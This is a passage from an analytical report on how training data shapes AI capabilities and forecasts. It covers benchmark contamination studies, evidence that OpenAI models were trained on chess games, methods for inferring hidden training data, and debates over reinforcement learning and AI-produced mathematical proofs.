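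The same researchers found signs of leaks in post-training. On 9 of 63 command-line tasks, the output of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The researchers also asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody. Its answer included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, which were not in the instructions. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so this example is less conclusive than a copied spelling mistake.

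Training experiments give better estimates of how much leaks raise scores. In *FineVision* (2025), between 2% and 3% of the images in three older training sets also appeared in common benchmarks. When the researchers removed the overlap and retrained models that answer questions about images, their scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for a model trained on the researchers' own dataset.

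Deliberate contamination has a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six entire benchmarks. This model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while a version fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5%. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test questions, reached 61.2%, so in this case a large amount of legitimate practice helped more than training on the benchmarks themselves.

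Leaks can also help with questions that did not leak. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new programming tasks whose answers depended on invented information that a model could not work out. Singh put each task in the training data of only one of two otherwise comparable versions of a model, then compared the versions on that task. Exposure raised accuracy for both model families and in both subject areas tested. It also helped when Singh reworded the tasks or replaced them with different ones that had the same structure. Testing a model on paraphrased questions therefore does not fully remove the effect of a leak.

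When test questions leak into the data early in pretraining, later training on other text can erase most of the advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions early in a training run, then continued with a large amount of ordinary text. The advantage mostly faded, but it was still detectable for questions the model had seen 144 times. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), a single copy of the MATH test in the pretraining data gave models a lower loss on that test than the fitted scaling law predicted for unlimited compute on clean data. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect. These results suggest that stray copies of a test on the web matter less than repeated copies near the end of training.

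Ordinary leaks thus seem to add a few points, and heavy ones 10 or more. That could explain part of a small surprise on an old public benchmark, but not a miss as large as the nearly 38 points on MATH in 2022, unless the leak was massive. Leaks are also a poor explanation for gains on new tests. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, has public solutions for 38 of its 84 tasks. If newer models had memorised those solutions, they should have improved more on those tasks than on the others. There was no clear difference, although the uncertainty was large. Gemini models improved by 5.8 points more on the tasks with solutions, but GPT models improved by 2.9 points less.

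### Whether algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which is everything that computing power doesn't explain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that the second term is misleading because better data accounts for a large part of that progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also points out that the usual measure is how much less computing power developers need to reach the same ability, and that better data reduces the computing power needed just as better algorithms do.

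Beren's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training method as Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. He attributes this mainly to synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that target the abilities benchmarks measure. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and suggests an experiment that would train old and new model designs on old and new data.

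*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind from 2026. The researchers trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They measured improvement as a compute multiplier, which is 10 if a new text collection lets a model reach a given score with a tenth of the computing power. From 2019 to 2025, better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and better model recipes gave one of 3.7. Because the multipliers combine by multiplication, their contributions are compared using logarithms, which attribute about two thirds of the combined gain to data.

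The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/84,000 of the number used for Llama 2 70B. The researchers suspect that filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text, and that many improvements in model design only help at larger scales. They used no synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Their ten tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, the format in which Dominguez-Olmedo's team found that practice inflated progress. The combined gain was about 1.6 times a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 3 times a year for the whole field, so much of the progress did not show up in the experiment.

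*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, offers a rival account. Most of the innovations the group tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale. When the group extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025, these innovations together made up less than 10% of the total improvement, and two innovations whose benefits grow with computing power accounted for 91%. An experiment with tiny models would barely detect innovations of the second kind, so both findings could be correct at their own scales.

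Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that higher training compute explained 80–90% of performance differences among frontier models. This would leave at most a fifth for everything else, including undisclosed data. But models trained with more compute also tend to have better data, so a regression that includes only compute counts some of the effect of data as an effect of compute.

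Data could have driven most algorithmic progress without secret data causing most surprises. The corpora in the 2019–2025 experiment were all public, so any forecaster could have followed their improvement. A forecaster who extends a past trend also includes the effect of past improvements in data, even without knowing what they were. Data progress surprises that forecaster only when it speeds up, slows down or shifts to different skills, as it did when developers began training on the test task in late 2023.

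## Inferring hidden data from a released model, with chess as the example

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can sometimes infer something about it from the model's behavior. One of the best-known attempts concerns chess. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives instead of replying to messages as a chat model does. Slatton (2023) reported the same day that it played chess at around 1800 Elo. He had earlier tried to build a chess program on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, expecting about 1000 Elo, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

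Elo is a rating scale on which only differences matter. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in their games. A player rated 1800 is a good club player.

To play, the model continues a game written in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the plain-text format websites use to store chess games. After "1. e4" it might write "e5". In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected the model to a chess site, where it made several thousand moves, all of them legal, and played well in positions that had never appeared online.

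For *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher spent about $100 on 878 games between OpenAI models and chess programs, and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at around 1750 Elo. The model produced an illegal move in 70 of its 439 ordinary games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine that he had set to weaker levels. But in 49 of those 70 games the "move" was "1-0", the notation for a win by White, and the model was nearly always playing Black in a lost position. If those count as resignations, only about 5% of the games contained a truly illegal move.

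### Evidence for a lot of chess data

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), each model got the same prompt to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists the blogger's four possible explanations: instruction training destroys chess skill that large models otherwise have, this model was trained on more chess games, its architecture differs, or different kinds of training data compete. Others suspected that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine.

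OpenAI has confirmed that it trained a related model, GPT-4, on chess games. An appendix to its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the pretraining data included games in PGN format, all between players rated 1800 or higher. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Still, the rating limit suggests that OpenAI selected the games deliberately, since games collected incidentally by a web crawl would have included many weak players.

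In *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, Greenblatt estimated how much chess was in the training data of two other OpenAI completion models. During pretraining, a marker separates each document from the next, so a model learns what kinds of text tend to follow the marker. Given only the marker, it writes a new document. Sampling each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it should produce a mix of documents similar to the training data. Chess games made up 4% of the outputs from davinci-002 and 1% of those from babbage-002.

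These are shares of documents, and the share of tokens is probably smaller. The marker comes once before each document, so a short chess game counts as much as a book. For example, if 4 in every 100 documents were chess games of 500 tokens and the other 96 averaged 2,000 tokens (both lengths are invented), chess would make up 2,000 of 194,000 tokens, or about 1%. Greenblatt also guesses about 1%, or perhaps less. Even that would be a lot of chess, given that Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens.

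Greenblatt warns that OpenAI may have further trained these two models on a mix with more chess than the pretraining data. They are also not the model that surprised people. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI announced all three as replacements for its older completion models, so they may have had similar training data, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

### A skill that the chat format hides

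GPT-4 had certainly trained on chess games, yet its chat version played badly, so something besides data must matter. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes how Dynomight later got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two prompt changes that helped most were including three examples of a position and a valid reply, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before choosing its own. Repeating the moves may have returned it to the task of continuing a written game.

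Other experiments also found that the format had a large effect. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes training gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of the model, on chess. The model played much better when given the game so far as a single block of text than as alternating messages. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT could follow the rules for 30 moves, about as well as a decent club player who couldn't see the board, if each message contained the full list of moves. In matches that Adam Karvonen ran between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, GPT-4 lost many games by proposing illegal moves.

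However, the right format doesn't help a model that never learned to play. text-davinci-003, whose named replacement was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was also a completion model. It made an illegal move in 72 of the 73 games Acher ran with it, usually within about a dozen moves. Both models had instruction training, so such training doesn't always destroy the skill.

In Dynomight's matches, base models from other developers played about as badly as their chat versions. This suggests the base models had little chess skill that chat training could have hidden. But a commenter objected that the matches prompted base models with an instruction rather than a partial game to continue, which could have made them look weaker than they were.

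### Architecture, model size and a hidden engine

The evidence for an unusual architecture is weak. OpenAI has published little about the design of these models, and nobody has compared designs on the same chess data. In the Llama and Mamba experiments, architecture affected the relation between general loss and test loss far less than data did.

Model size affects chess skill. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested models of many sizes on puzzles that ask for the best move. All the models had been pretrained on chess games, and before any training on puzzles, the larger ones solved more of them. Acher also recalls a version of the much smaller GPT-2 that had trained on 3.5 million chess games. It made legal moves and played standard openings well, but it soon blundered.

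The OpenAI researchers also fine-tuned their models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles. This raised the average score, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as before or slightly worse. The skill needed for hard positions must therefore have come mainly from pretraining.

A test by Carlini provides good evidence against a hidden engine. He gave the model a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model copied this by moving its own king out, one of the worst replies available. People often do this in casual games, but an engine trying to win would not.

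Carlini then found absurd but legal sequences of moves that led to the same positions as real chess puzzles. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences as after the real ones. An engine should do equally well with both, because it only needs the current position. Carlini suggests that the model either imitated the weak players who would make such moves or lost track of the board.

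Some of the illegal outputs in Acher's games also look like pieces of game files. One was the start of a clock reading, and another was an opening bracket followed by "Leko", a grandmaster's name. A model that learned chess from annotated games could easily produce such text in place of a move.

### Karpathy's version of the story

At a conference in 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that the models' chess improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that many people took this for general progress (transcript in Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). He thinks it improved because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess to the pretraining data. He gives this as one example of how uneven abilities follow from developers' choices about data and practice.

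Karpathy's claim that OpenAI deliberately added chess games fits the appendix. His claim that the amount was "huge" has less support, because the appendix gives no quantity and Greenblatt's percentages are for other models. Karpathy also says he saw the information on the internet, so his account isn't independent confirmation from inside the company.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is only partly right. *A chess game against GPT-4*, an early player's report, describes GPT-4 as much better than GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 proposed illegal moves from move 31. Both were chat models, but the strongest model at chess that people found in 2023 belonged to the GPT-3.5 family and beat the chat version of GPT-4. Karpathy also says that GPT-4 improved far more than it would have without the added games. That is plausible, but OpenAI has never published a comparison between versions trained with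 and without those games.

### How much of the surprise data explains

Training data probably explains why OpenAI's models could play chess at all. Their data included many games by good players, in the same notation the testers used, and Willison noted in November 2024 that no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. The data doesn't explain why GPT-4 played worse than a less capable model, since that difference came largely from how people asked for the moves.

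The way testers prompt a model can change how much of a surprise its training data explains, as an example with partly invented ratings shows. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about the data predicts 1000 Elo for both gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the chat version of GPT-4. Another forecaster, who knows the data included chess games, predicts 1600 for both. The rating of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is 1800, and GPT-4's depends on how the testers prompt it.

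| Prompting of GPT-4 | GPT-4's rating | Total squared error without data information | Total squared error with it | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 700 | 730,000 | 850,000 | −16% |
| Good | 1700 | 1,130,000 | 50,000 | 96% |

The information removes nearly all the forecasting error when the prompting is good, but makes the forecasts worse overall when the prompting is poor, because it leads the forecaster to expect a skill that the test doesn't bring out.

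To separate the causes properly, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without chess games and test both versions in both formats. Outsiders can no longer do much to separate them. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002 for shutdown on September 28, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It is also closing self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

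### Newer models on chess puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a harder test for a model that has mainly learned to continue games. It has 100 new positions, each with a single best move. A program generated them by playing six random moves for each side and then letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. The model receives only a text description of the board, so it can't rely on the earlier moves as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did.

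When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. Five human players each tried a sample of 20 puzzles. The best two, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, got 75% right, while a player rated 1700 got 47% of 19 puzzles right. The samples were slightly harder for AI models than the full set, so these figures may understate the human level a little. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that fixed problems such as models running out of tokens before they answered. Scores were broadly similar to those on the first version.

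AI has advanced so much since December 2025 that the 40% figure is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Even for the models of that time, it is weak evidence that developers left chess out of the training data. A model could have been trained on millions of games and still have trouble finding the best move in an unusual position.

### What sampling from an empty prompt can measure

Greenblatt's method works for any topic that is easy to recognise in a model's output. Its random error is simple to calculate. If a proportion p of n outputs are chess games, the standard error is

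√(p(1 − p)/n)

If 4% of 1,000 outputs are chess games, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate at which the model writes chess games is probably between about 2.8% and 5.2%. Rare topics need many more samples. If none of the 1,000 outputs concerns a topic, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 3 million documents in a corpus of a billion.

The systematic error is harder to estimate, because a model doesn't reproduce its training mix perfectly and later training can change what it writes. If davinci-002 and babbage-002 had the same data, at least one of the two estimates, 4% and 1%, is wrong by a factor of two or more. They may have had different data, though, in which case the gap isn't evidence about the method's accuracy. Researchers could measure the error directly by sampling from an open model such as Olmo 3 and comparing the results with its known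 mix.

Sampling from an empty prompt requires a completion model that accepts raw text, such as a downloadable base model or the models OpenAI offered through its paid completion interface. A chat interface adds its own text around each message, so the user can't supply an empty document. When OpenAI announced the replacement models, it had no plans to release more through its completion interface, so the method is of little use for the company's current models.

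### Membership tests

A membership test checks whether a particular document was in the training data. Testers usually compare the model's loss on the document with its loss on similar text that it can't have seen. For chess, they could compare the model's loss on games played before its training cutoff with its loss on later games from the same website.

Tests of whether a single document was in the training data are rarely reliable. As with leaked test questions, a low loss may only mean that the text is predictable, and many moves in a chess game are forced or obvious. A document that appeared only once among trillions of tokens may also leave very little trace. Later training can erase most of a document's effect, so a test's error rate depends heavily on how often the document appeared in training and how late.

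Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms when few of the candidate documents were in the training corpus. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the corpus, and a test correctly flags 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 60 of the 100 and 990 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 6% of the flagged documents were in the corpus.

Testing a whole collection works better than testing one document, because random differences between documents average out. Suppose, for illustration, that having seen a game in training lowers the model's loss on it by 0.02 bits per token, while losses on different games have a standard deviation of 0.2. The effect on one game is a tenth of the ordinary variation. But if the tester compares 10,000 possibly seen games with 10,000 unseen ones, the standard error of the difference in average loss is 0.2 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.003,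 and the effect is about seven times as large. The tester still has to make sure that the groups are comparable, since a change in popular openings could also make later games harder to predict.

This version is more useful to a forecaster, who needs to know whether a developer trained on a large body of material and seldom cares about a single document. Both versions need the probabilities that the model assigns to text the tester supplies. Anyone can calculate these for a model with open weights (parameters that the public can download). Users of a paid interface can get them only if the provider reports them.

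### Predicting frequencies from internal representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimate how often a term occurred in training from the numbers a model computes internally. For the relation "lead singer of", let s be the list of numbers that represents John Lennon in a middle layer of the model, and o the list from which the model produces its answer, The Beatles. The researchers approximate everything the model does between the two with

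o ≈ W·s + b

where W is a table of numbers and b a list, both of which they calculate from eight examples of the relation. They check whether the formula gives the same answers as the model. They also measure how often they can use it to change the model's answer to a different one, such as another singer's band.

The second measure had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two names occurred together in the training data. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the formula worked almost perfectly for relations whose pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

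The researchers then reversed the calculation by training a statistical model to predict frequencies in one language model's data from such measurements. They tested it on a second language model, treating that model's data as secret. The table shows how often the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Predicted frequency | Model with "secret" data | With internal measurements | With only answer probabilities and accuracy | Guessing the average |
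|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, such as The Beatles | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| The answer | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Both names together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Both names together | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The internal measurements clearly help predict how often a single term appears in GPT-J's training data, but some predictions are very far off. The estimate for Boötes, a constellation, was 346 times too high. The estimate for "Princess Diana" was 4.6 times too low when it was based on a question about Prince William's mother, and 207 times too low when the same question was about Prince Harry's.

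The method is less useful for factual recall, where the relevant count is how often the two names occur together. On OLMo-7B it was hardly better than guessing the average. Roughly a quarter to a third of its predictions were off by more than a factor of ten, and on the BLOOM trivia slope a tenfold error would shift a forecast by about 10 points. A forecaster could probably do as well by counting in a public corpus, since Kandpal's team found that different corpora rank facts in much the same order.

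The method also covers only facts that connect one name to another, so it can't estimate how many chess games a model was trained on. Merullo and colleagues suggest a similar approach might show whether a developer used a particular kind of data, such as Java code, but they haven't tested this. The method also needs open weights, because ordinary paid interfaces don't give access to a model's internal calculations. It therefore can't be used on the leading commercial models.

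## Accounting for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and original results

A complete published list of pretraining sources would still omit much of what a current model learns from, such as its own answers during reinforcement learning and synthetic text from other models.

### Data that doesn't exist until training begins

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model write several answers to the same problem. A grader scores each answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce those that scored below it. The updated model writes the next batch of answers, so the training text changes as the model does.

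In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 problems of 100 tokens each, and its model writes eight answers of 2,000 tokens to each problem. The problems contain 10 million tokens, and a single pass through them produces 1.6 billion tokens of answers. An outsider who obtained every problem would have less than 1% of the total text.

A model also learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because when all eight answers are wrong, none is above average. A model that succeeds once in 10 attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight, but the chance is only 0.8% for a model that succeeds once in 1,000.

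The same environments can therefore help one model far more than another, and test scores before training may not show which model will benefit more. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, with correct grading, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A forecaster who knew the environments and both starting scores would have expected similar results.

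For this stage of training, a forecaster would learn most from the list of environments, the grading rules, the length of training and the model's initial success rate. Length alone can matter a lot, as it did in Olmo 3's extended training run.

### Faster progress where software can check the answer

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability, and that reasoning models drove the change. The three are a combination of many benchmarks, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizon calculated by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

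The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which fits the idea that practice caused the acceleration in the other measures. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

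Within a few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning, had their models write out their reasoning, and spent more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI's trends can't separate these causes. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Progress may have sped up less in other subjects.

A forecaster in 2024 who knew that developers were about to expand reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming could have raised their forecasts for those subjects. A list of the web pages and books used for training would have been little help, because it would not have included the developers' plans.

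### Why random rewards improved some models

If reinforcement learning taught a model everything it gained during training, a faulty grader should prevent those gains. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The researchers then trained separate copies with different rules for rewarding answers.

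| Rule for rewarding an answer | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| It matches a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random draw, with a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained the same way mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. The researchers conclude that differences in pretraining explain at least part of this contrast.

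One difference is that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were random. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without.

If the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, increasing the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would raise the total score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Using code in every answer would raise it to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code can therefore explain only about half of the 21.4 points, unless training also made the answers with code more accurate.

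In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit built into GRPO, which stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at 5% reaches it at 6%, but a token that starts at 90% never does, because it would have to rise to 108%. Random rewards push probabilities in both directions, but the limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes a competing view that this bias is too small to matter, and treats the question as open.

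Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after Qwen2.5's release, neither model completed any problem word for word. When the researchers then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

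They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from how they had asked the questions. The untrained model scored far higher without its standard chat format, and training largely raised its score with that format to the level it had already reached without it.

But leaks can't be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that faulty rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although it almost never wrote code. Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at the end of pretraining with the same model after 5 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained both on the same sets of stored answers, with the same random rewards, and repeated each combination 16 times.

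| Model that wrote the answers | Model trained on them | Score before | Best score after | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The best scores give too favourable an impression. In the second row, the 16 runs gained about 72 points in total, and 66.5 of those came from a single run. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. Picking out the successful run also requires knowing the right answers. These uneven results make the two studies easier to reconcile, since a method that occasionally works very well but usually does almost nothing would look unreliable to Wu's team.

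The midtraining data was only five billion tokens of selected, task-focused text, about 0.1% of the amount used in pretraining, but it changed how the model responded to identical further training. A forecaster might overlook so small an entry in a list of data sources ordered by size. To predict the effects of reinforcement learning, an outsider needs to know about both the environments and the earlier data. If a developer disclosed only one of them, forecasts might be little better than before.

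### The data-first view

The machine learning researcher Leandro von Werra thinks data explains most of the unevenness in what models can do. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, he argues that models do well on tasks their developers trained them on, are fragile on new ones, and show "no notable signs of generalization".

His main example is programming. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, holds finished programs and discussions of what went wrong, and it records more than a billion saved changes a year. Models improved at mathematics once developers collected enough good text. Qwen2.5-Math's developers gathered up to a trillion tokens of it, nearly 40 times as much as Google had used for Minerva. Experimental science is harder because published papers mostly report results. Failed experiments, changes of plan and conversations between colleagues rarely reach the web,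 and a model can't invent reliable substitutes for them without running real experiments.

In a talk at Sequoia Capital's 2026 conference, Andrej Karpathy summed up a similar explanation as "verifiable" plus "labs care". Models become very good at tasks that software can grade if the developer thinks the ability is valuable enough to build environments for it. Programming meets both conditions. Other tasks would be easy to grade, but developers haven't worked on them.

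Karpathy illustrates the resulting unevenness with the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The best models at the time recommended walking, though they could reorganise a 100,000-line program. Single questions like this are weak evidence because developers often fix the famous ones, as Karpathy thinks they have already done with an earlier one, counting the letters in "strawberry".

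Forecasters can use Karpathy's version without knowing what is in the training data, which von Werra's version requires. Anyone can judge whether software could grade a task and whether customers would pay for the ability. Epoch AI's findings fit Karpathy's rule reasonably well. The rule's weakness is that people can explain any result afterwards by appealing to whether "labs care" about the ability. To test it fairly, a forecaster would have to write down in advance which abilities developers care about, perhaps judging by their hiring or their purchases of training tasks.

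### Results that were in no corpus

The most difficult cases for the data-first view are answers that nobody had written down. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

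In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, but the permanent has no minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the new proofs show that no method can calculate the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Both companies' proofs have versions that the proof checker Lean can verify.

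In a smaller experiment designed to exclude known answers, eleven mathematicians chose 10 research problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI a week to solve them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks an unreleased model solved at least five.

These results rule out the claim that models don't generalise, at least in mathematics. A defender of the data-first view can still reply that success in mathematics was predictable, even if the particular theorems weren't. Mathematics has a vast written record, proof checkers can grade practice without a human, and developers cared about it. On this account, heavy training produced a general skill at proving things, which models then applied to unsolved problems.

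The reply is convincing about where the breakthroughs happened. A forecaster who accepted it in 2025 would have expected original results in mathematics before experimental biology. But the reply relies mostly on public facts. Von Werra and Karpathy reached their conclusions from published papers and general knowledge of the industry, so secrecy can't be the main reason other people didn't reach them. The reply also includes no date or estimate of how hard a problem the models would be able to solve.

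Benjamin Todd forecast a 7% chance of new insights of this kind. If the event counts as having happened, his squared error was 0.93², or about 0.86. To explain half of that error, information about training data would have had to raise his forecast to about 34%. A full list of a developer's mathematics environments, with the hours spent in each, might have done that. A list of its pretraining sources probably wouldn't have, since people already assumed those sources included most published mathematics.

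### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The ideas behind an original result can also come from human help or from the AI's own work on the problem, neither of which an inventory of training data would include. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents worked at once to show that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The agents could run code and search a stored copy of the internet. They wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, more than were used in Olmo 3's whole midtraining stage. Staff gave them the solution to an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, and later passed useful ideas between groups.

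Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. By August 15 they had shown that the Euler equations can also produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster had been putting their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its own effort on September 1, after hearing a rumour that it later linked to the pair. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data, and he isn't accusing anyone.

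OpenAI first wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It couldn't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes OpenAI's statement a day later that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

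This denial covers the August breakthrough but not earlier work, and Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the pair had worked on the problem for almost a year. Willison also complains that AI companies don't explain what they mean when they say they use customers' data to improve their models.

The proofs alone can't establish where the ideas came from. OpenAI's proof for the Euler equations uses no outside force, while the pair's does, which is evidence against simple copying. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does use a smooth force, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing that approach. But the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it earlier. The official statement of the prize problem also allows a smooth force in two of its four versions, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four. The agents could therefore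 have arrived at the method from published papers and the problem statement alone.

OpenAI's terms of service don't settle the question either. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and that it excludes business accounts by default. Live Science couldn't establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

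Dated records of which user sessions entered each training set could rule out the training route if they showed that the drafts were absent. If the drafts were present, OpenAI would still have to find out whether they had made any difference, which is very hard for a few documents among trillions of tokens. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, without which outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account.

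Whether the drafts influenced the result matters for forecasting as well as for credit. If they had no influence, the result is good evidence that AI can solve famous problems starting from published research. If they did help, forecasters should be more cautious about predicting that AI will solve problems on which no mathematician has made recent progress. Even if no draft reached the model, OpenAI may have learned from the rumour where effort was likely to succeed.

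### When one model writes another's data

Distillation means training one model on text written by another. It lets a developer pass on an ability without repeating the training that first produced it. Von Werra's example is DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason by a complicated process of reinforcement learning. Developers then fine-tuned much smaller models on R1's written solutions, and those models learned to reason too.

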